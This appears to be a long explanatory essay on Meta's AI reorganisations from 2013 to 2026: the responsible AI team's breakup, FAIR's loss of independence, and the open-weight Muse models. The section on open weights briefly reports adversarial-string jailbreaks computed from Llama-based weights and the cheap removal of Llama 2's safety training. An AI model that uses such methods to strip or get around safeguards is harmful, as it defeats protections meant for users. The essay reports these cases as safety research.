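Some of the best support for this view comes from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a study that is otherwise critical of technology companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done responsible AI work at such companies. The 25 included four people who worked in machine learning without an ethics role, interviewed to show how others saw the ethics staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They published the study five months before RAI's breakup and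 disguised the companies' names, so it is not direct evidence about Meta.

Product teams often contacted the interviewees too late, for example when engineers had already trained a model and were about to launch it. Fixing a problem then meant rushing or missing a deadline. Consultations at the design stage went much better. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about this work. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. A director at one company said that small teams could not possibly keep auditing every product.

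That last objection applied to RAI, which was tiny for the number of models Meta was running. RAI also had little formal power to lose, and a researcher who attends the weekly product meeting may well achieve more than a central team that nobody has to consult.

### The case against it

A product manager decides how the team spends its time and money. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff were already asking product managers to pay for things like relabelling a flawed dataset, and that they met resistance when their advice threatened a launch date. Most product teams were friendly about it but felt they had to ship. Embedding safety researchers in product teams does nothing to relieve that pressure, and it makes them report to the product manager, who feels it most.

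Companies' targets make this worse. One interviewee had been an intern at a company that depended on engagement, where his job was to find evidence that it would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, so by default the product stayed as it was. An employee whose promotion depends on the product's targets has little reason to keep looking.

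Raising problems can also be risky. One interviewee, called Dave in the study, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he could see himself having to tell a team to abandon a launch, without the seniority or protection to do it safely. Several interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. The head of a central team can deliver such a message to a manager of similar rank, while embedded researchers may have to deliver it to the person who writes their performance review.

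When he was still technology chief, Schroepfer had told Hao that product teams would take on more of the work as a field matured, but that "the central team is still needed" to keep up with the latest research. Facebook had also compared RAI to its dedicated privacy and integrity teams.

*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* offers a different rule for AI teams in general: companies benefit from a central team while a technology is new and can move the work into business units as the technology matures. By that rule, RAI should eventually have disappeared. But generative AI was still very new to Meta's products in November 2023, so the rule gives little support to breaking up the team then. Meta seems to have accepted this reasoning for the technology itself, since the GenAI group was a new, dedicated team, but it didn't keep a similar team for the technology's risks.

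The arguments for embedding are good reasons to put safety staff in product teams, but not to close the central team as well. Schroepfer expected both to exist, and Kompella recommended involving ethics staff during development while keeping a separate layer of oversight for risk, law and compliance. When Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, it still had three other groups working on responsible AI, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In 2022 and 2023, Meta closed both of the central teams it had set up in 2018.

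### What repeated reorganisations do to safety staff

Ali and colleagues also found that reorganisations could do damage whatever structure they produced. Ethics staff in the study mostly lacked the authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion. They learned which engineer had influence on a team, cultivated sympathetic managers and presented fairness problems as product quality problems. A reorganisation breaks up those relationships, and the staff have to build new ones from scratch. It also scatters knowledge. The intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried.

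This part of the study has less evidence behind it than the rest. Several interviewees complained of frequent reorganisations, but the study describes only the intern's case in detail. The researchers asked more than 150 people to take part, and many refused because of nondisclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst experiences may have been too frightened to talk, so it is hard to know which way the refusals skew the results.

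The mechanism is plausible, though, and RAI fits it well. Between June 2022 and November 2023, its staff changed divisions, lost colleagues to layoffs and then split up. RAI's influence depended much more on personal relationships than that of a security team with the right to review every launch. Such a team could keep most of its influence through these changes, because product teams would still have to come to it.

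A few interviewees worked at companies with a more durable system. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any use the assessment marked as sensitive. Interviewees generally liked this arrangement. It could work with central or embedded staff, as long as the committee did not answer to the product team.

### How to tell whether embedding worked

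Ali and colleagues did not compare embedded teams with central ones, so their study does not show which works better. Meta's assurance that the staff would continue their work does not show this either, because people can lose their influence even if their job descriptions stay the same.

The most useful evidence would be a record of launches that embedded staff delayed, changed or stopped, with the reasons. A count of how often they gave advice would be much less useful. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. It would also help to know when the staff first saw each product, and whether they could appeal to someone outside the product group if its manager overruled them. If they never appealed, either the product managers almost always agreed with them or the staff did not feel safe appealing.

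As another test, Meta could show how many of the roughly 25 people still worked mainly on safety a year later, and whether anyone had taken over the fairness tests and system cards for ranking and ads. The best evidence would come from outsiders running the same tests, such as the paired housing ads that Imana and colleagues bought, on the same products before and after the change.

Failures are harder to interpret. If embedded staff warned about a harmful feature and a product manager launched it anyway, that would be strong evidence against embedding. A problem that nobody noticed would be weaker evidence, because a central team might have missed it too.

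## How FAIR lost its independent research agenda, 2013 to early 2025

In January 2024, two months after moving most of RAI's staff into the GenAI group, Meta moved FAIR into its product organisation too. FAIR's trouble began when it built Llama, which the product teams wanted very much. RAI, by contrast, had asked those teams to do things they often didn't want to do.

### How the lab worked

On 9 December 2013, Facebook announced the lab and a partnership with New York University, where LeCun was a professor. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (Lever, 2013) described the aim as making use of the social network's "massive trove of data".

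FAIR, one of two new AI teams, did fundamental research. The other team, Applied Machine Learning, which Quiñonero soon led, put the results into Facebook's products. Zuckerberg seated both teams next to his desk. A former leader told Hao that Zuckerberg moved people closer or further away as they gained or lost his favour. This arrangement protected FAIR because another team was responsible for product work and the chief executive sat nearby.

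LeCun modelled the lab on Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where he had worked earlier. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he described his method as hiring the best people, giving them what they need, pointing them in a good direction and getting out of the way. He thought that managers who interfere too much only get the results they expected. He also told the Financial Times that money "was clearly not going to be a problem", according to Inc.'s *Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026).

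FAIR researchers published early and released their code and data where they could. A handful started PyTorch, a set of software tools for building neural networks. Facebook released it in early 2017, and in less than two years it was the second-fastest-growing open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Facebook's review of the lab's first five years.

Managers also used publication to judge the work. LeCun told Manyika that a good idea might take twenty years to reach a product, so scientists need a way to "score something sooner", such as a conference paper that others cite. Managers find it very hard to predict what research will be worth, and they can learn a lot from outsiders' reactions. If a paper wins an award or gets 200 citations within months, the company should probably look at it.

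FAIR was never completely separate from the rest of the company. By its fifth anniversary it was part of a larger Facebook AI organisation, and LeCun had stepped down as director that year to become chief AI scientist. But its researchers still mostly chose their own projects.

### Why the company paid for it

Recruitment was the most immediate reason. Zuckerberg travelled to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to persuade researchers to join, as Meta (2023) recalled in a post for the lab's tenth anniversary. Scientists who publish can build a reputation they can take to another job, and LeCun said a company that forbids scientists to discuss their work will struggle to hire good ones.

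Facebook also used FAIR's research in its products. FAIR spent three years developing a new translation system, and Facebook reported that the switch to neural translation made its translations 11% more accurate on average and 2.5 times as fast. A search tool called FAISS began as a project to find similarities in users' preferences, which is important to an advertising business. Facebook made its money from ads, so releasing tools like these for free cost it little, and it benefited from other people's improvements to them.

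FAIR's independence meant that a lot of its work failed. Meta wrote in the anniversary post that for every breakthrough there were hundreds of ideas that didn't pan out. A very profitable company can tolerate that failure rate while each experiment is fairly cheap and no senior executive needs a particular result by a particular date. Both conditions ended in 2022 and 2023.

### The move into Reality Labs

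When Pesenti's AI division broke up in June 2022, FAIR went to Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. Bosworth wrote in Meta's announcement that the lab's mission and charter would "remain unchanged". There was a reason to combine the two, since glasses that pick up what their wearer sees and hears need AI to interpret it. Meta's *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR* later called FAIR "the ideal team" for taking language models in that direction.

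Zuckerberg has said that FAIR's move into Reality Labs changed little day to day. He told Heath in *Inside Meta's big AI reorg* that FAIR had "operated pretty independently" there and that he didn't think its leaders even went to Bosworth's staff meetings. But Goldman reported that the move prompted many FAIR researchers to leave.

Both accounts can be true. A researcher could keep the same project and still conclude that the lab, which once sat beside the chief executive, had lost status by joining a division that lost billions of dollars a year. FAIR kept its freedom but lost the applied AI colleagues whose job was to make its work useful, which left it more vulnerable when Meta's leaders next questioned its purpose.

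### The contest over computing power

The next loss came from competition within the research organisation. In 2022 a mostly American team at FAIR released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. A team in Paris began work on Llama, a smaller model that it thought could rival much larger ones. The teams fought over computing power because there wasn't enough for everyone, according to Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, which summarised a September 2023 report in The Information.

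The Information's sources said that many of Llama's authors had quit, embittered by the battle, and that Meta ultimately abandoned the rival model. The Information's article, as quoted by Slashdot, calls the other side "another Meta research team", while Maginative places both sides within FAIR. Either way, two groups of researchers were competing months before Meta had a product group for generative AI.

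This kind of shortage takes away researchers' independence even when nobody orders them to change projects. A researcher can just try an idea that needs little computing power. But training a large language model ties up a great many specialised chips for weeks, so somebody has to decide which model gets them. The researchers who are turned down are still allowed to pursue their projects but don't have the chips to do so.

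Industry analysts estimated that Meta received 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, as many as Microsoft and three times as many as any other customer, according to Kahn's *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (2024). But a bigger supply doesn't end competition for chips inside a company if its models grow too. Tian Yuandong, a former research director at FAIR, said in November 2025 that limited computing resources had caused conflicts inside the group as language models became a major focus, according to The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025). His account matters because he gave it under his own name, unlike the anonymous sources in The Information.

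### The Llama authors leave

The first Llama paper, published in February 2023, had 14 authors. More than half had left Meta by that September. Two of the departing researchers co-founded the French company Mistral AI, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple. Business Insider found from LinkedIn profiles that 11 of the 14 had left by May 2025, after an average of more than five years at the company. The three who remained were Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*

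The computing dispute probably made the exodus faster and more bitter, but some of it would have happened anyway. In 2023, people who had built a good language model could get money and job offers almost anywhere. All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Google paper introducing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had also left Google by then.

Whatever the cause, the people with the strongest claim to decide what Llama should become were leaving FAIR just as the rest of Meta took an interest in it.

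### How Llama moved to the GenAI group

FAIR released Llama on Friday, 24 February 2023. The following Monday, Zuckerberg announced the GenAI group, a "top-level product group" that would "turbocharge" Meta's work on generative AI. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) reports that the group would answer to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Zuckerberg must have planned the group before he could see how well Llama would do. He was more likely responding to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched three months earlier and which had made Meta look far behind.

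It is unclear exactly when FAIR lost control of Llama. Goldman credited FAIR with the first two versions and wrote that a team under Manohar Paluri, a vice president in the GenAI group, then took over. Kahn, writing 15 months before Goldman, credited Llama 2 to the GenAI group. Meta's anniversary post said only that "all of Meta" had put effort into the launch of Llama 2. Most plausibly, both groups worked on Llama 2 and control passed to GenAI during that work.

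The transfer made some sense. Turning a research model into an assistant for billions of people takes product engineers, safety testers and a release schedule, and FAIR's researchers had not joined the lab to do that kind of work. But the transfer also deprived FAIR of its best argument for getting more chips.

### The consolidation of January 2024

In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR out of Reality Labs and next to the GenAI group. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, and LeCun now reported to Cox instead of Bosworth. In a memo to staff that Heath obtained, Cox wrote that the change would "elevate the importance of AI research" and produce a more coherent research roadmap, with Llama as "the primary launch vehicle for progress towards AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work a person can.

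Zuckerberg told Heath that the change had been Bosworth's idea and that he didn't think it would feel very different. A former FAIR leader told Goldman it was a "blow". Cox's memo gives some support to the former leader's view, because a shared roadmap built around one family of models leaves researchers less room to choose their own projects. Cox also promised a "streamlined" process for taking new research through legal, policy and brand concerns. He presented this as a help to researchers, but Heise's *FAIR* reported that some at FAIR later resented extra checks on their papers.

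Meta had once left researchers alone partly to attract them, but now recruitment was a reason to give them a common goal. Kahn argued that much of the announcement was aimed at AI researchers Meta wanted to hire or keep. Zuckerberg told The Verge that many of the best researchers wanted to work on the more ambitious problems, and he advertised plans for 350,000 H100 chips. Pesenti had dismissed AGI as "technobabble" when he ran Meta's AI division. By 2024 Meta could make a better offer than in 2019 to a researcher who wanted to train huge models, but probably not to one who wanted to follow a hunch in robotics.

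Former employees told Goldman that Meta gave open-ended research steadily less priority after the consolidation. Google had merged its two main AI labs in 2023 for similar reasons. One former FAIR researcher said that labs at Google and Microsoft had also become less supportive of an academic mindset. Microsoft makes most of its money from software and cloud computing, so if he was right, reliance on advertising can't be the whole explanation.

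### What the product teams lost

Bosworth has provided some of the best evidence that the change went too far. In a July 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), he said that Meta had pulled all its research into building Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". Normally some researchers improve the current model while others look for new approaches. To make Llama 3 as good as possible, Bosworth said, the teams had "pulled forward all the future bets". When they started building Llama 4, Meta had fallen behind on reasoning and on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text.

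LeCun described a different failure to the Financial Times, according to Inc. He said his side had "a lot of new ideas and really cool stuff", but the people building Llama chose what was "safe and proved".

In Bosworth's account Meta had run out of new ideas, while in LeCun's it had plenty and ignored them. Each man has a reason to prefer his own version, since Bosworth's makes a management failure look like an accident and LeCun's makes his lab look neglected. They may also have meant different research. LeCun has long doubted that language models are the best route to intelligence, so his favourite projects might not have improved one. But in both accounts exploratory research had stopped contributing to Meta's main model, even though Pesenti's reorganisation and the January 2024 consolidation were both supposed to strengthen the link between them.

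### Pineau's resignation and the argument over FAIR's decline

On 1 April 2025, days before Meta released Llama 4 to a poor reception, Pineau announced that she would leave at the end of May. She had been at Meta for eight years and had led FAIR since 2023. She wrote that in the race to develop AI, it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work", according to Associated Press' *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025). She named no successor, and LeCun ran the lab while Meta looked for one.

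A former employee told Goldman that FAIR had been "dying a slow death", and other former members of the team described it similarly. At least eight leading researchers had left in the previous year. A researcher who had left in 2023 to found a start-up said that Zuckerberg "clearly values GenAI over FAIR at this point".

LeCun replied by email that this was "more like a new beginning". With the GenAI group responsible for products, FAIR could return to long-term research on what he calls advanced machine intelligence, meaning systems that understand the physical world, remember and plan. Pineau also said that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research and FAIR as a distinct organisation, and that she was leaving because the time was right for her.

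His argument has a precedent in the lab's history. FAIR did some of its best work when another team was responsible for products, and the GenAI group could have taken on that responsibility, as Applied Machine Learning did in 2014. But for this to work, FAIR needed its own computing power and a leader with access to Zuckerberg. In April 2025 it had no permanent head, and Meta would not say how it divided its chips. In its statement to Goldman, Meta defended FAIR's long-term goals partly on the grounds that they would "ultimately allow us to build our best products".

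Some former insiders regretted the change less. Meijer, the engineer who said it would be great if FAIR disappeared, thought that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities unrestricted funding, and that their own labs should work closely with product teams. This is a serious alternative, but a university group can't easily train a model at Meta's scale, and nobody at Meta had proposed sending FAIR's budget to universities. Another former researcher expected the lab to survive because industry moves in cycles. He said it was time to exploit known ideas and that exploration would "come back very soon".

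The former staff made the stronger case about the recent past. LeCun and the optimists were mostly making a prediction, and in April 2025 there was still little evidence to test it against.

### How much of FAIR's work was safety research?

FAIR's founders wanted to understand intelligence, and concerns about AI safety had little effect on most of the lab's research. Some of that research was still useful for safety.

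Mask R-CNN, which won a best paper award at a major computer vision conference in 2017, finds and identifies each object in a picture and marks which pixels belong to it. Earlier systems tended either to draw a rough box around an object or to label pixels without telling one person from the next. Facebook wrote that this line of work underpinned its tools for detecting objectionable content and for automatically describing photos to people with impaired sight. The research also led to camera effects. Because safety was only one of several uses, nobody had to justify the work on safety grounds alone, which helped it survive.

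**Marking AI-made images.** Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at FAIR and Inria, a French research institute, published a watermarking method called Stable Signature in 2023. It worked like this:

1. The researchers trained one network to hide a 48-bit message in a picture and another to read it back, even from a cropped or compressed copy.
2. They kept the reader and used it to retrain the last part of an image generator, which turns the model's internal result into pixels, until every picture it made contained the same 48 bits.
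3. To check a suspicious picture, they ran the reader on it and counted how many of its 48 bits matched the signature.

An unmarked picture should match about 24 of the 48 bits by chance. Only about one in three million would match 41 or more, so a match that good is strong evidence that the picture came from the marked generator. The method still recognised more than 90% of pictures after the researchers cropped away nine-tenths of the content.

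Watermarks matter most for open models, whose users can edit the code. With earlier open generators, a user could delete the line that added the watermark. Stable Signature puts the watermark in the generator's weights, which makes it harder to remove, although a skilled user can still retrain the generator to weaken it. The method doesn't help identify pictures from generators that never had a watermark.

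LeCun made the most ambitious proposal, planning under constraints, in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He was still promoting it in Paris in early 2025, where he called for systems that plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

Developers shape a language model's behavior by having people rate its answers and then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind they liked. LeCun objected, in his conversation with Manyika, that the possible questions are endless, so training will always miss some. That is a problem for safety as well as accuracy, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in its usual wording may comply when the request is worded oddly.

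His alternative relies on a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. The system imagines many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the one with the lowest total cost:

Total cost = cost of missing the goal + cost of breaking any guardrail

The designers build in the guardrails, and the system can't change them. For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between a 30-second route through a crowded doorway and a 45-second route around it. It picks the route with the lower score, which is the time in seconds plus a guardrail penalty of 1,000 for any collision it predicts. If it predicts a collision in the doorway, the routes score 1,030 and 45, so it goes around.

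The advantage over training alone is that the guardrail applies to every plan, including plans for situations nobody foresaw. But it depends on accurate predictions. If the robot wrongly predicts that the crowd will part, its cost function gives the routes 30 and 45, and it drives into the doorway. LeCun's world models are also designed to leave out details they can't predict, because forecasting every pixel of a video is hopeless, and a guardrail can't protect something the model leaves out. A collision is easy to define, but nobody knows how to write a cost function for "don't manipulate people" that a very capable planner couldn't get around. By early 2025 FAIR had published parts of such a system, but the guardrails were still mostly an idea.

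### LeCun's view of the risks

The proposal shows that LeCun saw controlling advanced AI as a serious engineering problem, but he did not think advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI soon becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity were "complete B.S." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for their work on neural networks, have warned that AI could cause human extinction.

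They disagree less about how far AI can go than this suggests. LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day match human intelligence in all domains. He expected this to require several conceptual breakthroughs, which would leave time to build in controls. He also expected that "we will still be their boss" when AI systems are smarter than people, much as a professor directs brilliant students.

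The argument about time has weakened as language models have improved. The comparison with students has a deeper problem, because it assumes that a very capable AI would accept instructions, which Hinton and Bengio doubt. A professor can direct a brilliant student because the student broadly accepts the arrangement and has a career to lose. Alignment research tries to find out whether a very capable AI would accept instructions in the same way.

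FAIR's researchers could choose their own topics, but LeCun, the lab's most influential scientist, thought the danger from advanced models was remote. His opinion may help explain why so little of the lab's best-known work dealt with deception or loss of control in those models, even while the lab was independent of product managers.

### Do open weights help safety?

FAIR's largest contribution to safety research may have been the models it gave away. LeCun agreed to work on Llama only if Meta made it open and free, according to Inc. Arguing for openness in general, he told Manyika that researchers who keep their work secret fool themselves, and that a really hard problem needs the whole scientific community. Meta wrote in its anniversary post that sharing work openly also held FAIR to higher standards of responsibility.

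Most of these arguments are about publishing papers and code. Releasing the weights of a capable model is a different decision, because it gives people a working system that nobody can take back.

The Llama models provided evidence for both sides. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, a chatbot built on Llama, to compute strings of apparent nonsense that made it answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT. The method requires access to a model's weights, so open models let outsiders find a flaw that closed chatbots shared. That year, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2's chat models with one graphics chip and less than $200.

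For Llama 2 the benefits probably outweighed the harm, because the model couldn't give a criminal much more help than a search engine could. The balance gets worse as models improve, since removing safeguards still costs little but an unguarded model could do more damage. LeCun accepted that a company could become more selective about what it publishes, for safety reasons, as work gets closer to deployment, but he warned that secrecy would slow the work down.

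FAIR no longer had much say in where that threshold should be for Meta's best models. Once Llama belonged to the GenAI group, product executives and Zuckerberg decided whether to release the next version's weights, and they could stop releasing them whenever openness no longer suited the business.

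## Meta Superintelligence Labs and FAIR's new task

The GenAI group released Llama 4 in April 2025. FAIR hadn't built it, but the model did so badly that Zuckerberg reorganised all of Meta's AI work, and FAIR lost most of the independence it still had.

### Llama 4's benchmark scores

Critics widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). Meta had also published benchmark scores that the released model couldn't match. Companies publish these scores, which measure performance on a fixed set of questions or tasks, so that customers can compare models. Meta later admitted that some of Llama 4's scores came from versions it never released, which had extra training for particular kinds of task.

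LeCun later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit". He had reasons to criticise the GenAI group, which had taken over Llama from his lab, but Meta's admission supports his main point.

Meta had released Llama 4's weights, so anyone could run and test the ordinary version. With a closed model, outsiders can test only the version the company chooses to serve.

Bosworth later said Meta had stopped feeding new research into its models, which would have been a reason to give FAIR more support. Zuckerberg instead mostly hired outsiders and, according to Built In, chose the new team himself.

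### From the May split to the August memo

Meta's first response was a modest reorganization in May 2025, when Cox divided the generative AI staff into two teams, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Connor Hayes took charge of products such as the Meta AI assistant. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel ran AGI Foundations, which kept responsibility for Llama. FAIR stayed separate and lost only one team working on multimedia.

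This arrangement lasted only weeks for FAIR. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. The shares carried no votes, so Meta did not gain formal control of Scale, but Scale's chief executive, Wang, joined Meta. Goldman noted that Wang was not a computer scientist, which might displease the many scientists who would now work under him.

On 30 June, Zuckerberg told staff that MSL "includes all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", along with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. He also named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By mid-August Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from other companies, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Built In cited, and several had pay packages worth $100 million or more. Most of MSL's leaders were also new to the company.

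In late July, Zuckerberg named one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of the superintelligence group. Zhao had worked on the original ChatGPT and on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. LeCun would stay on as FAIR's chief scientist and report to Wang, according to *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025). Zhao, a specialist in language models, therefore had a larger scientific role at Meta than LeCun, who doubted that language models were the best route to intelligence.

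Wang's August memo then split MSL into its four teams and dissolved AGI Foundations, which was about three months old. Wang sent its members to the product, infrastructure and FAIR teams, so some of the people who had worked on Llama 4 moved to FAIR. Apparently none joined TBD Lab, the team that would build Llama 4's successor, which Built In noted was not on the list.

This was Meta's fourth AI overhaul in less than six months, and the company froze hiring in the division around the same time. Built In quoted two outside business consultants who thought the freeze was sensible. Some of Meta's longer-serving researchers were less patient, and a few had already left.

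### What FAIR had to do for TBD Lab

FAIR was supposed to be an "innovation engine" that fed its research directly into TBD Lab's training runs. Those runs are so expensive that an idea has to look promising before anyone tries it in one.

Meta has not explained how TBD Lab chooses among FAIR's ideas. But Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the launch post for MSL's first model, describes how the company tested changes to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Researchers trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a curve to show how performance improved with more computing power. They then compared how much computing power the old and new recipes needed to reach the same performance. Such curves often look roughly like this:

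Error = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power, α is how quickly the error falls as C grows, and A depends on the recipe. If a new recipe lowers A and leaves α unchanged, the old recipe needs (old A ÷ new A)^(1/α) times as much computing power to do equally well. Suppose α is 0.05 and the new recipe cuts A by 11%. The old recipe then needs (1 ÷ 0.89)^20, or about ten, times as much. A small reduction in error can therefore save many chips. Meta reported a saving of this size when its new recipe matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

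This kind of test is useful for finding better ways to train the sort of model Meta already builds. It probably wouldn't show the value of LeCun's world models, which are a different sort of system. It also wouldn't show the value of Stable Signature, FAIR's watermarking method, because a watermark doesn't make a model more capable. If TBD Lab judged FAIR's work mainly in this way, someone would have had to argue separately for research that was useful for safety.

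The plan still had a good case behind it. LeCun had complained that the people building Llama ignored his side's new ideas, and Wang was offering FAIR a direct way to get its ideas into Meta's main model. A researcher might also find improving a model that millions of people use more satisfying than collecting citations.

But TBD Lab, not FAIR, ran the training, and it needed ideas for its next model, while some of FAIR's best work had taken years to become useful. It is unclear how much of FAIR's time the new task was supposed to take. LeCun and Rob Fergus still ran FAIR, and they may have protected some of its older projects.

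The plan also gave Meta a new reason to keep research secret, because publishing a method used in its next model would help competitors.

### The extra review before publication

In autumn 2025, Kalley Huang and Cory Weinberg reported in The Information that FAIR's research would have to pass an additional review before publication. Two people told them about the rule, and six said that some of FAIR's staff saw it as a new limit on their freedom. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cited six people as sources for the stricter review itself, but it was summarising the same report and so adds no independent confirmation.

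Meta has not published the rule. Outsiders don't know who reviewed papers, what the reviewers looked for or whether they blocked any. FAIR's work already went through legal, policy and brand checks, so the rule added a step to an existing process.

Staff had a practical reason to object, since researchers with no recent papers have a harder time finding another job. In September, LeCun told colleagues that perhaps he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist, two sources told The Information. The Decoder reported that Zhao's appointment was part of the reason. LeCun gave up the post that November, weeks after Meta cut jobs at FAIR.

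Meta's best argument for holding papers back is competition. If a FAIR researcher finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the computing power, publishing it lets OpenAI and Google do the same, and they may not publish their own findings in return. There can also be safety reasons, as LeCun accepted.

These arguments justify reviewing methods that TBD Lab plans to use, or that could help someone do serious harm. They are much weaker for most other research. Meta loses little if a competitor copies its watermark, and the public gains. Reviewing everything would also let someone at Meta delay a paper that made one of its products look bad. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a researcher choosing between two projects might well avoid the one more likely to be delayed.

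### Muse and open weights

The new team began moving away from openness in the summer of 2025. It abandoned Behemoth, the largest Llama model, and considered keeping its replacement closed, according to a New York Times report that Built In cited.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without its weights. The model ran in Meta's own apps, and only selected partners could use it in their own software. Kahn noted that this made it even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any customer could build on. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta's shares rose 6% on the day of the release, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

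He kept that promise, though not with Meta's best models. In August the company released Muse Glimmer, a fairly small open model with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it released the much larger Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them, or about 5%, at a time.

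Muse Spark Open was a new name for an older model, Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta had already released its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September, and the larger Muse Wonder models three days before the open release. Albergotti described the Muse family as open source that September, but Muse Wonder has stayed closed.

Version 1.2 came out between 9 July and 2 September, and its weights followed after a fairly short delay of roughly six to fourteen weeks. Outside researchers can look for flaws in version 1.2 that newer models may share, as Zou and colleagues did with a chatbot built on Llama. Muse Wonder makes this search harder because it has a larger underlying model that outsiders can't inspect.

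Meta said the open model could run on two top-end Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory. The weights would fit at one byte per parameter, which takes 816 gigabytes, but not at the two bytes researchers often use. A small research group could therefore run and study a compressed copy, but would need far more equipment to retrain the model.

The EU's AI Act gave Meta little reason to open its newest models. The act exempts open models from some requirements, but the exemption doesn't cover models it classes as posing a systemic risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that frontier models fall into that class and that Meta had not decided whether to release the weights of version 1.3.

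By then, Meta was also charging developers to use Muse Wonder, at $4 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), according to Chen (2026) in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. Facebook had no AI business to undercut when FAIR gave away PyTorch, but a free copy of Muse Wonder would compete with Meta's paid service. The terms for Muse Spark Open seem to reflect this, since they limit commercial use but let what Meta called "many developers" use the model for free.

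In October 2026, Meta announced $2 million in grants for five American universities, along with access to its latest models. One project is developing a camera system that detects when a baby's breathing tube slips out of place. Another looks for early signs of heart failure in routine scans and medical records. In November, Meta described further work on epilepsy and rare diseases.

This research is useful, but it replaces little of what FAIR used to offer. The grants average $400,000 per university, and one of the $100 million pay packages would have funded the programme fifty times over. The grants also support research that uses Meta's models, whereas Meijer had argued for giving universities unrestricted money. The projects Meta described are in medicine, and none of them tests whether Meta's models are safe.

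### Did Meta catch up?

By its own aims, Meta did much better with Muse Spark than it had with Llama 4. The model was competitive in April 2026, although it trailed on some important tests. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 92.7% to 94.3%. It came first on a difficult health benchmark, but Meta acknowledged that it was behind on coding and long autonomous tasks.

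Those were Meta's own figures, which deserve some suspicion after Llama 4. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports Meta's claim in July that version 1.1 surpassed earlier models from all three rivals. Better evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many tests on each model and combines the results into an index. Its September result appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), its October result in Chen, and its November result in its own *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

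| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 |
| 13 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 |
| 9 November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Several, including Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 in late October |

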